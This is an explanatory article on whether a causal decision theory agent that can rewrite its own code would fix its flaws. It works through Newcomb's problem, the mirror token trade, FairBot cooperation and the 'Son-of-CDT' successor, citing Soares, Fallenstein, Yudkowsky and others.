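# Would a causal decision theory agent rewrite itself to fix its own flaws?

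## Causal decision theory and agents that can rewrite themselves

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers developed CDT during the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in answer to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, describes CDT as the academic standard. Statisticians and economists use the same kind of reasoning under other names.

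CDT also has a well-known weakness. In some situations, its followers predictably end up poorer than agents who choose differently. A person may have to accept this, but a computer program that can edit its own code could also change how it decides. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent would remove some of the behaviour that makes it poorer and deliberately keep the rest.

### Evaluating an act by its effects

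The most explicit versions of CDT use a causal graph, a diagram in which every variable is a node and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The agent's own act is one of the nodes. In the version that builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, the agent reasons like this:

1. Set the act to one of the available options, cutting the arrows that lead into it.
2. Leave the causes of the act alone, along with everything else that the act does not affect.
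3. Recompute whatever lies downstream of the act, and work out the expected utility.
4. Repeat for the other options and take the one with the highest figure.

Pearl's name for the first step is an intervention. The imagined world that results is a causal counterfactual: what would happen if the act alone were different and only its effects followed. As a formula, the expected utility of an act a is

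EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and "do(a)" means that the agent has set the act to a, as opposed to merely learning that a happened. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the same quantity more compactly as E(U(a)).

There are other formulations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* goes through several. The philosopher David Lewis's is worth having as well, because it shows what the agent holds fixed:

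EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The agent's probability for each hypothesis, P(K), is the same whichever act a it is considering.

That is usually right. Nate Soares's blog essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014) gives an example. A fortune teller reads palms, and experiments have confirmed that she can predict who will do well in life. Nine in ten people who get a good fortune prosper. A surgeon offers to alter a client's palm so that it gives a good reading, which costs $10. A good destiny is worth $100 and a bad one $10. The client thinks the two are equally likely, and the palm does not affect destiny.

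Setting surgery to "yes" changes the fortune, which is downstream of the surgery, but not the destiny, whose probabilities stay at one half each. The client's expected payoff is then ½ × $90 + ½ × $0 = $45. With surgery set to "no", it is ½ × $100 + ½ × $10 = $55, so a CDT agent leaves its palms as they are.

The CDT agent is right to ignore the nine-in-ten statistic when valuing the surgery. The statistic describes people whose palms are natural, and an operation breaks the link that made those palms informative. Someone who applied the statistic anyway would value the operation at 0.9 × $90 = $81 and choose to have it. Any proposed repair of the theory must also ignore the correlation in this case.

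The main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), under which the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. It ranks acts by E(U | A = a), the expected utility conditional on the act, with no intervention. An EDT agent would also decline the palm surgery, because in Soares's model having the operation is not evidence about destiny. The theories can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. In such cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, the causal theorist prefers the efficacious act to the auspicious one. In the smoking lesion problem, as described in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a 99% chance of a fatal cancer, against 1% for everyone else. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, while escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smoking were a sure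 sign of the lesion, and abstaining a sure sign of not having it, an EDT agent would value smoking at $11,000 and abstaining at $990,000, so it would abstain. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking does not change its chance of cancer. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who has already noticed its own craving learns nothing more from smoking, so EDT allows smoking too.

### Connections that are not causal

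CDT gets into difficulty when other people, and possibly other programs, take an agent's reasoning into account, which a lesion cannot do. A decision is Newcomblike when something the agent does not cause, such as a prediction or a copy's choice, still depends on how the agent decides. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put money in a box, or left it empty, based on a forecast of the agent's choice. Soares, in *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* (2014), counts any situation in which another agent has even partial knowledge of the first one's decision algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a broader definition, whose essential feature is that a worse act is correlated with a good state of the world that the act does not cause. This includes medical cases like the lesion. The narrower definition is more useful for an agent that can rewrite itself,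 because changing how it decides would not affect a lesion.

The agent has a logical connection to a copy or a good predictor. Two events are logically connected when they are tied together because both result from the same algorithm, without either causing the other. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither affects the other, so smashing one would not change the other's display. But as long as both work, it makes no sense to suppose that the sum comes out differently on only one of them.

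A logical connection differs from an ordinary causal connection, such as the one between a calculator and a scribe who writes down whatever appears on its display. It also differs from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. A logical connection can also be imperfect. A cosmic ray might corrupt one of the sums, or a predictor might be right only most of the time, which would weaken the connection but not eliminate it.

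When a CDT agent evaluates an act, it recomputes the probabilities of everything downstream of that act but leaves the probability of a copy's choice, or of a predictor's forecast, unchanged. Soares argues that the agent goes wrong by treating everything it does not cause as independent of it. That treatment is correct for palms and destinies, but with an exact copy it means considering impossible combinations in which the two act differently. Causal decision theorists see no mistake, because nothing the agent does now can affect the copy's choice or the predictor's forecast.

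The procedure is also hard to apply to software, because it needs a graph on which the agent's act is a single node, and an accurate description of a computer contains transistors but no node labelled "act". Soares and Fallenstein point out that the boundary is hardest to draw when an agent runs across several machines. In their own cases they give each copy a separate node, which is natural enough but also disconnects the copies from one another.

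This can happen without exact copies or superhuman predictors. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014), Soares describes a shy candidate on the way to a job interview. If he comes across as confident, he will get the job, worth $100,000, however he then behaves. If he comes across as shy, he gets nothing for acting timidly, and acting boldly makes the interviewer laugh at him, which costs him the equivalent of $10. He will look confident if he knows he will act boldly and shy if he knows he will act timidly.

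Once the interview is under way, the interviewer has already formed a first impression. Let q be the probability that it was good. Timid behaviour has an expected value of $100,000 × q, and bold behaviour has the same value minus $10 × (1 − q). A candidate who reasons causally therefore acts timidly to avoid risking a $10 embarrassment. He knew beforehand that he would reason this way, so he looked shy when he walked in, and he does not get the job.

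### Rewriting as an act

The obvious advice to the candidate is to decide the night before. Precommitting, which philosophers also call binding, means fixing a later choice now so that one won't reconsider it when the time comes. People do this with contracts and promises, with varying success. A program can do it through self-modification, which means changing the decision procedure that governs its later choices. It might add a single fixed answer ("be bold in interviews") or replace the whole procedure.

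A CDT agent evaluates rewriting itself as it would any other act, using the same four steps. It supposes that it rewrites itself, holds the past fixed, and recomputes what follows. The rewrite can affect the agent's own later choices and the reactions of anyone who later finds out what those choices will be, but not a copy that somebody made last week or a forecast that a predictor has already written down.

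On the night before the interview, this calculation favours the rewrite. Precommitting to boldness causes a confident demeanour, which causes a good impression, so the rewrite is worth $100,000. Halfway through the interview, the interviewer has already formed an opinion, so the same rewrite causes only bold behaviour and has a small negative value. The agent's preferences and decision theory have not changed between the two times.

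Yudkowsky and Soares use two offers to show that CDT agents are selective about precommitment. A CDT agent in the lesion problem would refuse to make a binding promise never to smoke, because it would give up $1,000 without affecting the lesion. But it would readily make a binding promise about its choice in Newcomb's problem before the predictor has made a forecast, because the promise could affect that forecast.

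A decision procedure has reflective consistency if an agent using it would not, by that procedure's own standard, prefer to replace it with another. CDT lacks this property, as the candidate's case shows. In the evening, the candidate uses causal reasoning and concludes that it would be better not to use it the next morning. Soares and Fallenstein also use an older term, saying that CDT is not "self-recommending".

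Yudkowsky and Soares think this disqualifies CDT as the theory of rational choice, although they give it credit for letting an agent recognise the theory's flaws. Many causal theorists are not persuaded. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a position on which it can be rational to cultivate a disposition in advance, even though the act it later produces is irrational. This position is consistent because it separates how to prepare for a situation from what to do once in it.

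### Whether the agent can be left to correct itself

Even if the lack of reflective consistency is a defect, the designers of an advanced AI system might not need to find the right decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein themselves raise the proposal that designers could start with CDT, flaws included, and leave the agent to work towards something better. On this proposal, a capable agent would notice where its way of deciding loses and would have a strong incentive to change it. It could do so because choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982.

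The proposal is half right, and Soares himself had promoted the correct half. When he crossposted his first essay, *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, to the forum LessWrong, he introduced it as the start of an explanation of why any sufficiently powerful intelligence built on CDT would soon rewrite itself to stop using CDT. But at the end of his essay on everyday Newcomblike problems, he asks whether such an agent would fix all of CDT's flaws. He answers "no" and leaves the argument for later.

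The paper with Fallenstein gives the argument. An agent choosing a new decision procedure has to compare the candidates using its present one. Besides preferences over outcomes, it needs a way to work out what would happen if it adopted each candidate, and a CDT agent uses causal counterfactuals. Two agents with identical preferences can therefore disagree about whether a rewrite is an improvement, if one counts logical connections and the other counts only causal ones. When a CDT agent loses money through a logical connection that is already in place, it does not count stopping that loss as a benefit of a rewrite. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the outcome as an agent that gives up CDT for future dilemmas but keeps using it in any Newcomblike problem already under way.

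Sjölander's work supports the same conclusion, although he compares theories from the outside and does not discuss self-modification. His model of Newcomb's problem has a separate variable for the decision theory an agent follows, and he asks what would happen if someone changed it. That depends on whether the change would affect the prediction. A predictor who goes by age, sex and education would make the same prediction as before, so the agent would gain nothing from the change. A predictor who watches the agent's eye movements or neural activity might detect the change and predict differently.

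Whether an agent with access to its own code can affect a prediction by rewriting itself depends largely on whether it gets the chance before or after its connection to the prediction is formed. That connection is formed when somebody copies the agent, obtains its source code or finishes predicting it. For this purpose, a forecast made tomorrow from last year's code counts as dating from last year.

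## A trade against one's own copy, before and after the copying

Copying forms the logical connection that is easiest to analyse, because a copy needs no skill at prediction. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares gives an example he calls the token trade. Two players sit in separate rooms, one red and one green, and cannot communicate. The player in the red room starts with a green token, and the player in the green room starts with a red one. Each decides whether to keep the token or give it to the experimenter, who passes it to the other player. Each player then cashes in any tokens they hold, receiving $200 for a token that matches their room and $100 for one that doesn't.

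| | Other player gives | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives** | $200 each | agent $0, other $300 |
| **Agent keeps** | agent $300, other $0 | $100 each |

This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's standard example of two people who each gain by letting the other down, but who both lose out if they both do it. If p is the probability that the other player gives, a CDT agent values its options like this:

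- Giving: $200 × p
- Keeping: $300 × p + $100 × (1 − p), which comes to $200 × p + $100

Keeping is worth $100 more at every value of p. Game theorists call such an option dominant because it is better whatever the other player does. The agent therefore doesn't need to work out what the other player expects it to do, which might otherwise lead to circular reasoning. Soares largely accepts this reasoning when the opponent is a stranger who also uses CDT. Such an opponent will certainly keep its token, so anyone playing against it should keep theirs.

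### The same trade against an exact copy

In Soares's mirror token trade, the experimenter clones the player and makes the two clones play each other. The colours of the rooms could lead them to act differently, so Soares suggests imagining a deterministic program that cannot tell red from green and plays against a copy of itself. Then only two of the four outcomes are possible. Either both give and get $200 each, or both keep and get $100 each.

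A CDT agent still keeps its token, because it holds p fixed while comparing its options and so gets the same two figures as before. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares describes how such an agent would reason. Whether other agents made from its template give or keep, it should keep, either to take advantage of them or to avoid ending up with nothing. But the agent is made from that template too, so it cannot choose separately from the others.

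CDT agents still defect when the stakes are higher. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two psychological twins get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A CDT agent calculates that defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does, so two CDT agents both defect and get $1,000 each. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT agents imagine breaking too many of the correlations between their acts and the world, whereas EDT agents cannot imagine breaking any.

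Many causal decision theorists think keeping is rational even here, and they can point out that keeping is still dominant. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a set of comments to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Soares replies that "I defect while my twin cooperates" is not a possibility. Among the outcomes that can happen, both giving is better than both keeping. On this account, the two sides agree that nobody should take a dominated option but disagree about which outcomes belong in the payoff table.

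### Two chances to rewrite

So far the agent can only give or keep. Soares and Fallenstein also let it edit its own code, in the following order:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The two copies play the trade.

Their paper scores the outcomes from 0 to 3, which at $100 a point gives the payoffs of the token trade. Suppose the agent knows the whole schedule from the start and wants only money for itself.

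The agent's first chance to rewrite itself comes before the copying. If it leaves its code alone, two CDT agents will meet in the trade, both will keep their tokens, and it will get $100. If it rewrites itself to give when it faces its copy, the copy will have the new code too, both will give, and it will get $200. Because the rewrite happens before the copying, it causes what both agents do. The agent therefore counts the extra $100 as an effect of the rewrite and rewrites itself.

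The rewrite also has to last through the second chance to rewrite. If the agent only stored an instruction to give the token and left CDT in charge of later edits, each copy would delete the instruction as soon as it could. The agent therefore has to replace the procedure that decides about rewrites as well as the one that decides about tokens.

To see why a copy would delete the instruction, suppose the agent doesn't rewrite itself before it is copied. Each of the two resulting CDT agents then considers whether to rewrite itself to give in the trade. Let p be the probability that the other copy gives, whether because it rewrites itself or for some other reason.

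| | Rewrite to give (200p) | Leave the code alone (200p + 100) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | $0 | $100 |
| p = ½ | $100 | $200 |
| p = 1 | $200 | $300 |

Rewriting looks $100 worse in every row, so neither copy does it. Each copy would pay up to $100 to avoid the change, although the agent would have paid up to $100 to make it before the copying.

Both copies are making the same calculation, so they will reach the same answer. If they rewrite themselves, each gets $200, and if they leave their code alone, each gets $100. No row of the table compares those two results. A CDT agent can even know that its copy reasons just as it does, conclude that the copy will keep, and set p to zero. It then expects $100 from leaving its code alone, which is what it gets. If it is making a mistake, the mistake is in expecting $0 from rewriting, which it never tests because it never rewrites.

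Soares and Fallenstein point out that a programmer who can edit the agent after the copying, but before it acts, should make it keep its token. The figures in the table are correct for her, because her edit changes only one copy. At the second chance, the CDT agent calculates as if it were in her position, even though the other copy is running the same calculation as the agent, not the programmer's. Someone writing the original program, knowing it will play against itself, should not make it a CDT agent.

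### Same preferences, different counterfactuals

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that what changed between the two chances was the agent's way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Its preferences stayed the same, since it wants money for itself throughout, and it learned nothing new, since it knew from the start that someone was going to copy it. They call the combination of an agent's preferences and its method of constructing counterfactuals its "optimization target", and they say that CDT's target drifts over time.

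At the first chance, the copy does not exist yet. Rewriting itself would change the copy's code, so when the agent imagines the rewrite, it imagines a different copy too. At the second chance, the agent constructs a new counterfactual in which it holds the copy's code fixed, because nothing it does now can affect that code. The earlier agent can foresee this. It expects its later self to choose competently, but by a standard the earlier agent doesn't share, so it rewrites itself to prevent that choice.

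This drift matters to anyone hoping to leave the repair to the agent. Even if an engineer confirmed that every edit had preserved the agent's preferences, the agent would still turn down the rewrite at its second opportunity.

The claim that the preferences stay the same needs some care in this example, because copying creates a second person to pay. Before the copying, "money for me" could mean money for either successor, but afterwards each copy wants money only for itself. If the copies cared about their combined total, even a CDT agent would give, because giving raises that total by $100 whatever the other does (from $300 to $400, or from $200 to $300). Selfishness could therefore explain some of the reversal. But it does not by itself explain why the copies keep, since two selfish copies would each be $100 better off if both gave than if both kept. The same reversal also occurs in Newcomb's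 problem, where only one agent collects money.

### Copies that can read each other's code

The copies in the mirror trade know that they are alike, but neither can see the other's current code. Suppose instead that each copy reads the other's code after the second chance to rewrite and before the trade. A copy that rewrites itself then changes what the other copy reads, and a CDT agent takes that effect into account.

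*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) is a mathematical study of programs that read each other in this way. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots both find a proof and cooperate if their limits are high enough. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited computing power. In the original theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. The two FairBots can have different limits, whereas earlier schemes often required identical programs, so a trivial difference could stop the programs from cooperating.

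Suppose each copy can turn itself into a FairBot at the second chance. The other copy does the same with probability q, and otherwise remains a CDT agent that keeps its token. A FairBot facing a CDT agent finds no proof that the CDT agent will give, so both keep their tokens and get $100 each. Two FairBots give each other their tokens and get $200 each. Becoming a FairBot is worth $100 + $100 × q and remaining a CDT agent is worth $100, so CDT favours the rewrite at any q above zero.

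The rewrite has to happen before the copies read each other's code. If they have already read it, a rewrite affects only the copy's own choice, and giving looks $100 worse again. A CDT agent that is about to trade and cannot rewrite itself is in the same position. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* notes that an agent of this kind benefits from its decision to cooperate through a causal pathway that comes before it has computed the decision. When two FairBots play each other, neither one's choice causes the other's, yet one cannot defect while the other cooperates. The paper concludes that causal decision theory needs rethinking for programs whose source code others can inspect.

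### Copies that are not exact

People often dismiss the case because exact copies are rare outside software. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the copy need not be exact, and that extreme cases are still useful for defining the best available decision. In their example, the opponent is guaranteed to do the same as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite 10% of the time. With the token payoffs, giving is worth 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $0 = $180, and keeping is worth 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $120.

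Giving pays more on average whenever the two choices match more than 75% of the time. Below that, keeping pays more, because the choices differ often enough and a mismatch leaves the keeper with $300 and the giver with nothing. The opponent doesn't have to be a copy. Soares and Fallenstein also imagine an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If they do whatever they expect the agent to do, the figures are the same.

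The rate of matching matters to a CDT agent only before the copying, when the agent can still affect what goes into the copy. If the copy will match whatever the agent becomes 90% of the time, rewriting is worth $180, against $120 for staying as it is, so the agent rewrites. If they will match only 60% of the time, it sensibly leaves itself alone. After the copying, the rate of matching is not part of the calculation. The agent compares 200p with 200p + 100, whether the other player is its exact copy or a stranger.

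The 90% here is how often the two make the same choice, which may have little to do with how much code they share. Two programs that differ in a single line could choose differently every time. In his notes to Carlsmith, Soares stresses the opposite possibility, that very different agents can share the small part of themselves that decides a simple game. He imagines that he and Carlsmith would do the same short calculation in such a game and reach the same answer, but would draw different pictures if each had to make a child laugh.

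Soares also argues that imperfect copies and predictors raise no new issue for logical decision theorists, who choose as if setting the output of their algorithm wherever it runs. An uncertain case can be divided into one where the prediction is accurate and one where it is not. Everyone agrees about what to do when the prediction is wrong, and about how to combine the two cases. Soares says he has sketched a proof that anyone who disagrees with logical decision theorists about the uncertain case must therefore also disagree with them when the predictor is perfect.

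A causal theorist could resist part of this argument. CDT lets an agent divide up the possibilities only by facts that its act does not affect. Whether the copying was faultless is such a fact, but whether the agent and its copy will choose the same is not, at least by causal reasoning, because once the copy's choice is fixed, the agent's own choice settles whether they match. The argument therefore works well for faults in copying but is less secure for a predictor who is right nine times in ten for unknown reasons.

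### A rewrite before anyone plans a copy

The first chance in the timeline comes just before a copying that the agent expects. If it came years earlier, before anyone had thought of copying the agent, the agent could still give itself a rule to give its token in any trade against a copy made after that day. The rule costs nothing if no such trade happens. If the probability of one is r, the rule is worth $100 × r, so a CDT agent will adopt it as long as the editing costs less than that. The limit to later copies matters because an agent that gave its token to everyone would lose $100 in every trade with a stranger whose choice was unrelated to its own.

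So the agent doesn't need to know about the copying, but the copying must happen after the edit. Suppose someone secretly made a backup of the agent last night and will run it as the opponent next week. An edit this morning cannot affect the backup's code, so a CDT agent that knew about the backup would calculate that giving to it costs $100. If the agent only suspects there is a backup, the best rule by its own calculation is to give to copies made from now on and keep the $100 when facing any made earlier.

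Soares and Fallenstein note that, in general, CDT recommends at any given moment a rewrite that makes the agent act from then on according to the causal counterfactuals of that moment. The resulting procedure is known as Son-of-CDT. Its cutoff date seems arbitrary, because last night's backup is as much like the agent as a copy made this afternoon would be. If the backup has the same chance to edit itself, it will go through the same reasoning, and each will keep its token and get $100, when each could have had $200.

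### Whether an agent can intervene on a choice that its copy shares

A defender of CDT could accept all these figures and argue that Soares has applied a sound theory to the wrong graph. On this view, two copies running the same code can't choose differently, so a graph that lets the agent's choice vary by itself misrepresents the situation. If the intervention is instead on the template that both copies come from, the usual causal procedure recommends giving.

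*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows what this correction involves. In its graphs, each variable has an extra node for the mechanism that produces it, so an agent's decision has a node for its policy, the rule for what to do given each possible observation. When the opponent has identical source code, an intervention on that policy can be understood in two ways. It can change what the code physically compiles into on the agent's own machine, which leaves the copy as it was, or it can change how the code compiles wherever it exists, which changes both.

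The first is causation in Pearl's sense, and it leads to keeping the token. The second leads to giving the token, but it treats one copy's policy as depending on the other's when neither physically influences the other. MacDermott and colleagues call the resulting graph "logical-causal". The proposed correction therefore replaces the causal relation that gives CDT its name. Intervening on the template has a similar problem, because the agent could affect the template at its first chance to rewrite itself, but by its second chance the template is in the past.

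MacDermott and colleagues show that a CDT agent still defects against its twin when it chooses a policy instead of a single act. This "updateless" version of CDT picks the best policy without taking account of what it has observed. It defects because, in a physical causal graph, the agent's policy has no effect on the twin's. To cooperate, the agent needs a different account of what depends on its choice.

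MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in that account, which is that no one can yet describe an experiment to find out what would happen if a piece of code compiled differently everywhere. The quantities that CDT needs can, in principle, be found by experiment. An experimenter would find many similar agents in the same situation, assign them acts at random from outside, and record what they get. In the mirror trade, the agents assigned to keep would average $100 more than those assigned to give, as CDT predicts. But this shows only that CDT's figures are correct for acts that an outsider assigns, and no outsider assigns the acts when the two copies decide for themselves.

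Another response is that the agent should not think of itself as intervening at all, in which case CDT gives it no advice and so no bad advice. In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern argues that one can fill in the details of Newcomb's problem so that the agent should regard an intervention as impossible, or should be unsure whether it can intervene, and that these versions are still genuine decision problems. If he is right, a decision theory should give advice in them. It should also give advice to the copies, which must still give their tokens or keep them.

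### Whether a deterministic agent has a choice to make

The exact version of the case uses a deterministic program, which invites a more basic objection. Once the copying is complete, the code and inputs determine what both copies will do, and if nothing is left to choose, it makes no sense to say that CDT chooses badly.

But the program still has to compute its answer by comparing options. Chess programs can be deterministic too, and some play better than others because they compare moves better. In the mirror trade, a deterministic agent that compares $200 with $100 will give, and one that compares 200p with 200p + 100 will keep. It is reasonable to ask which comparison a programmer should put in.

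Determinism does raise a difficulty, and Soares and Fallenstein begin their paper with it. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one act, so to evaluate any other act it has to consider something that won't happen. Every decision theory has to deal with this. For an EDT agent that knows enough about itself, any act it won't take has probability zero, so expected utility conditional on that act is undefined.

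CDT has trouble here too. McNamara explains that the classic version of the theory relies on counterfactuals. On the standard account of counterfactuals, if the laws of nature are deterministic, then had someone chosen differently, either the laws would have been broken or the distant past would have been different (McNamara 2024, *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*).

The mirror trade has a similar pair of alternatives. Suppose both copies keep, and one asks what it would have received if it had given. If it imagines a last-moment fault in its own hardware, the other copy still keeps, so the answer is $0. If it imagines that their shared program had always been one that gives, the other copy gives too, so the answer is $200. A CDT agent uses the first answer. Determinism does not require it to, since in the second case the program gives without any fault.

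## Newcomb's problem when the agent can rewrite itself at seven o'clock

In Newcomb's problem, unlike the mirror trade, only one player receives a payoff. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969.

An excellent predictor, usually an alien called Omega, presents a player with two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. Omega has put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. Omega then leaves, and the player takes either box B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

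| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes box B only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent starts with some probability p that box B is full, and holds p fixed while it compares its options. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. For example, *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets p at 1%, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes. Omega predicted this, so box B is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

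An EDT agent lets the probability that the $1,000,000 is in the box depend on its act. If the predictor is right with probability R, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × R and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − R). In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) calculates that with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. EDT favours one-boxing whenever R is above 50.05%, so the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance.

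Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey that Carlsmith cites, 31% of them chose two boxes, 21% chose one, and 47% answered "other". Carlsmith is a one-boxer, but he sees the appeal of taking both. If the player asked a friend who could see into box B which choice would leave the player richer, the friend would say to take both boxes, whatever she saw inside.

Neal defends two-boxing with a more realistic predictor. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where someone predicts the residents' choices with 80% accuracy, perhaps from church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal argues that a resident who knew exactly how this information was connected to her choice would take both boxes. Because this holds whatever the connections are, he concludes that she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know them. He quotes a reply from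 the philosopher Arif Ahmed that learning the connections changes the problem, because her choice is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns them.

### A scan at eight o'clock

So far the player has had no way to prepare. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article from a website of technical explanations, supposes that a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. The agent will face Newcomb's problem later that morning, and everything depends on when Omega scans it:

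1. At 6am, Omega may scan the agent.
2. At 7am, the agent can rewrite itself.
3. At 8am, Omega may scan the agent, if it did not do so at 6am.
4. At 9am, Omega makes its prediction from the scan it has and fills box B or leaves it empty. The agent then chooses.

In the first case, Omega scans the agent at 8am and predicts its choice accurately. If the agent leaves itself alone at 7am, Omega will find a two-boxer, and the agent will get $1,000. If it turns itself into a one-boxer, it will get $1,000,000. The rewrite comes before the scan and affects what Omega finds, so a CDT agent counts the whole $999,000 difference as an effect of the rewrite and chooses to rewrite itself.

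If Omega is less accurate, a CDT agent at 7am does the same calculation that an EDT agent does at 9am. At 90% accuracy, becoming a one-boxer is worth $900,000 in expectation, and remaining a two-boxer is worth $101,000. The two theories agree at 7am because rewriting is both evidence that box B will be full and a cause of its being full.

This assumes that the rewrite would change the prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which changing an agent's decision theory changes the probability that the predictor expects it to take both boxes. Sjölander shows that one-boxing theories do better on average if Δ is greater than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the rewrite gives up $1,000 for certain, so it has to raise the probability of finding the million by more than 0.001. It would easily do so if the predictor scanned the agent's source code, but probably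 not if the predictor went by a church membership list.

### A scan at six o'clock

Now suppose Omega scanned the agent at 6am. When the agent can rewrite itself at 7am, Omega still hasn't put anything in box B and won't make its prediction until 9am. But nothing the agent does at 7am can change what Omega recorded in the scan.

Let q be the probability that Omega will fill box B. At 7am, the CDT agent compares two possible successors:

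- A one-boxing successor: $1,000,000 × q
- A two-boxing successor: $1,000,000 × q + $1,000

The one-boxing successor looks $1,000 worse whether Omega fills the box or not, so the agent does not create it.

A scan of the agent at 6am still shows how it will reason at 7am, including whether it will rewrite itself and what it will become. Arbital stresses that Omega expects to meet the same 9am algorithm whichever scan it uses. If the agent would turn itself into a one-boxer at 7am regardless of when it was scanned, Omega would predict this from the 6am scan and fill the box. Such agents get $1,000,000, while CDT agents get $1,000.

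A CDT agent can know that Omega foresaw its rewrite, and that Omega foresees every agent's rewrite correctly. It still calculates what would happen if it rewrote itself differently and the 6am scan stayed the same, and it finds that it would lose $1,000.

Arbital objects that this procedure can make the agent misjudge the payoff even of the act it chooses. Suppose two thirds of players take one box, and the agent starts out believing there is a two-thirds chance that box B is full. It values two-boxing at about $667,667 and one-boxing at about $666,667, so it takes both boxes and receives $1,000, about $666,667 less than it estimated.

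The objection is weaker than it looks, because only the $1,000 difference between the agent's values for two-boxing and one-boxing matters to the decision. Some causal theorists let the agent notice which way it is leaning, revise its probability and calculate again. In Newcomb's problem, it then expects the opaque box to be empty and values two-boxing at $1,000, which is what it gets. The two sides disagree about its other figure, $0 for one-boxing. An accurate Omega would have paid a one-boxer $1,000,000.

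### The successor that CDT writes

At 7am the agent may not know which of the two scans Omega will use. It can write a policy with a separate instruction for each case, as it could with older and newer copies. The best policy is to take one box if Omega uses a scan made after 7am and, by the agent's own calculation, both boxes if Omega uses a scan made before 7am.

| Successor | Scan at 8am | Scan at 6am, as calculated at 7am | Scan at 6am, amount received |
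|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 |
| Takes box B only if the scan came after 7am | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the columns that the agent can calculate at 7am, no successor does better than Son-of-CDT, in the bottom row. Son-of-CDT respects logical connections formed after the rewrite and ignores those formed before. Arbital's description is almost the same but begins with "in general we think", since the site offers no proof.

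Son-of-CDT's cutoff stays at 7am. Suppose the agent gets another chance to rewrite itself at noon, and Omega scanned it at 10am. An ordinary CDT agent at noon would see the 10am scan as beyond its influence and decide to take both boxes. Son-of-CDT was written to take one box whenever the scan came after 7am, and to protect that instruction from later edits, so it doesn't rewrite itself. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment of creation as having "magical significance", and notes that any agents Son-of-CDT creates will inherit the same cutoff.

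If an agent could first rewrite itself only at noon, its cutoff would be noon, and it would get only $1,000 from an Omega who had scanned it at 10am. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov compares the effect of delay to a gradual loss of values, in that a CDT agent stops caring about more and more of the world as it loses the ability to causally affect it. Becoming Son-of-CDT prevents further loss but does not make the agent care again about what is already out of its causal reach.

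The instruction for old scans also requires the agent to know which scans are old. Suppose it can't tell, and at 7am it puts the probability that Omega will use a new scan at s. A one-boxing successor then gains an expected $1,000,000 × s from its effect on new scans and gives up the $1,000 in box A, so it is worth having if s is more than one in a thousand. A CDT agent can therefore be nearly sure that Omega will use an old scan and still turn itself into a one-boxer. If the scan is in fact old, Omega foresaw this too, and the agent gets $1,000,000, whereas it would have got $1,000 if it had known the scan was old.

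### Whether the agent would write in the exception

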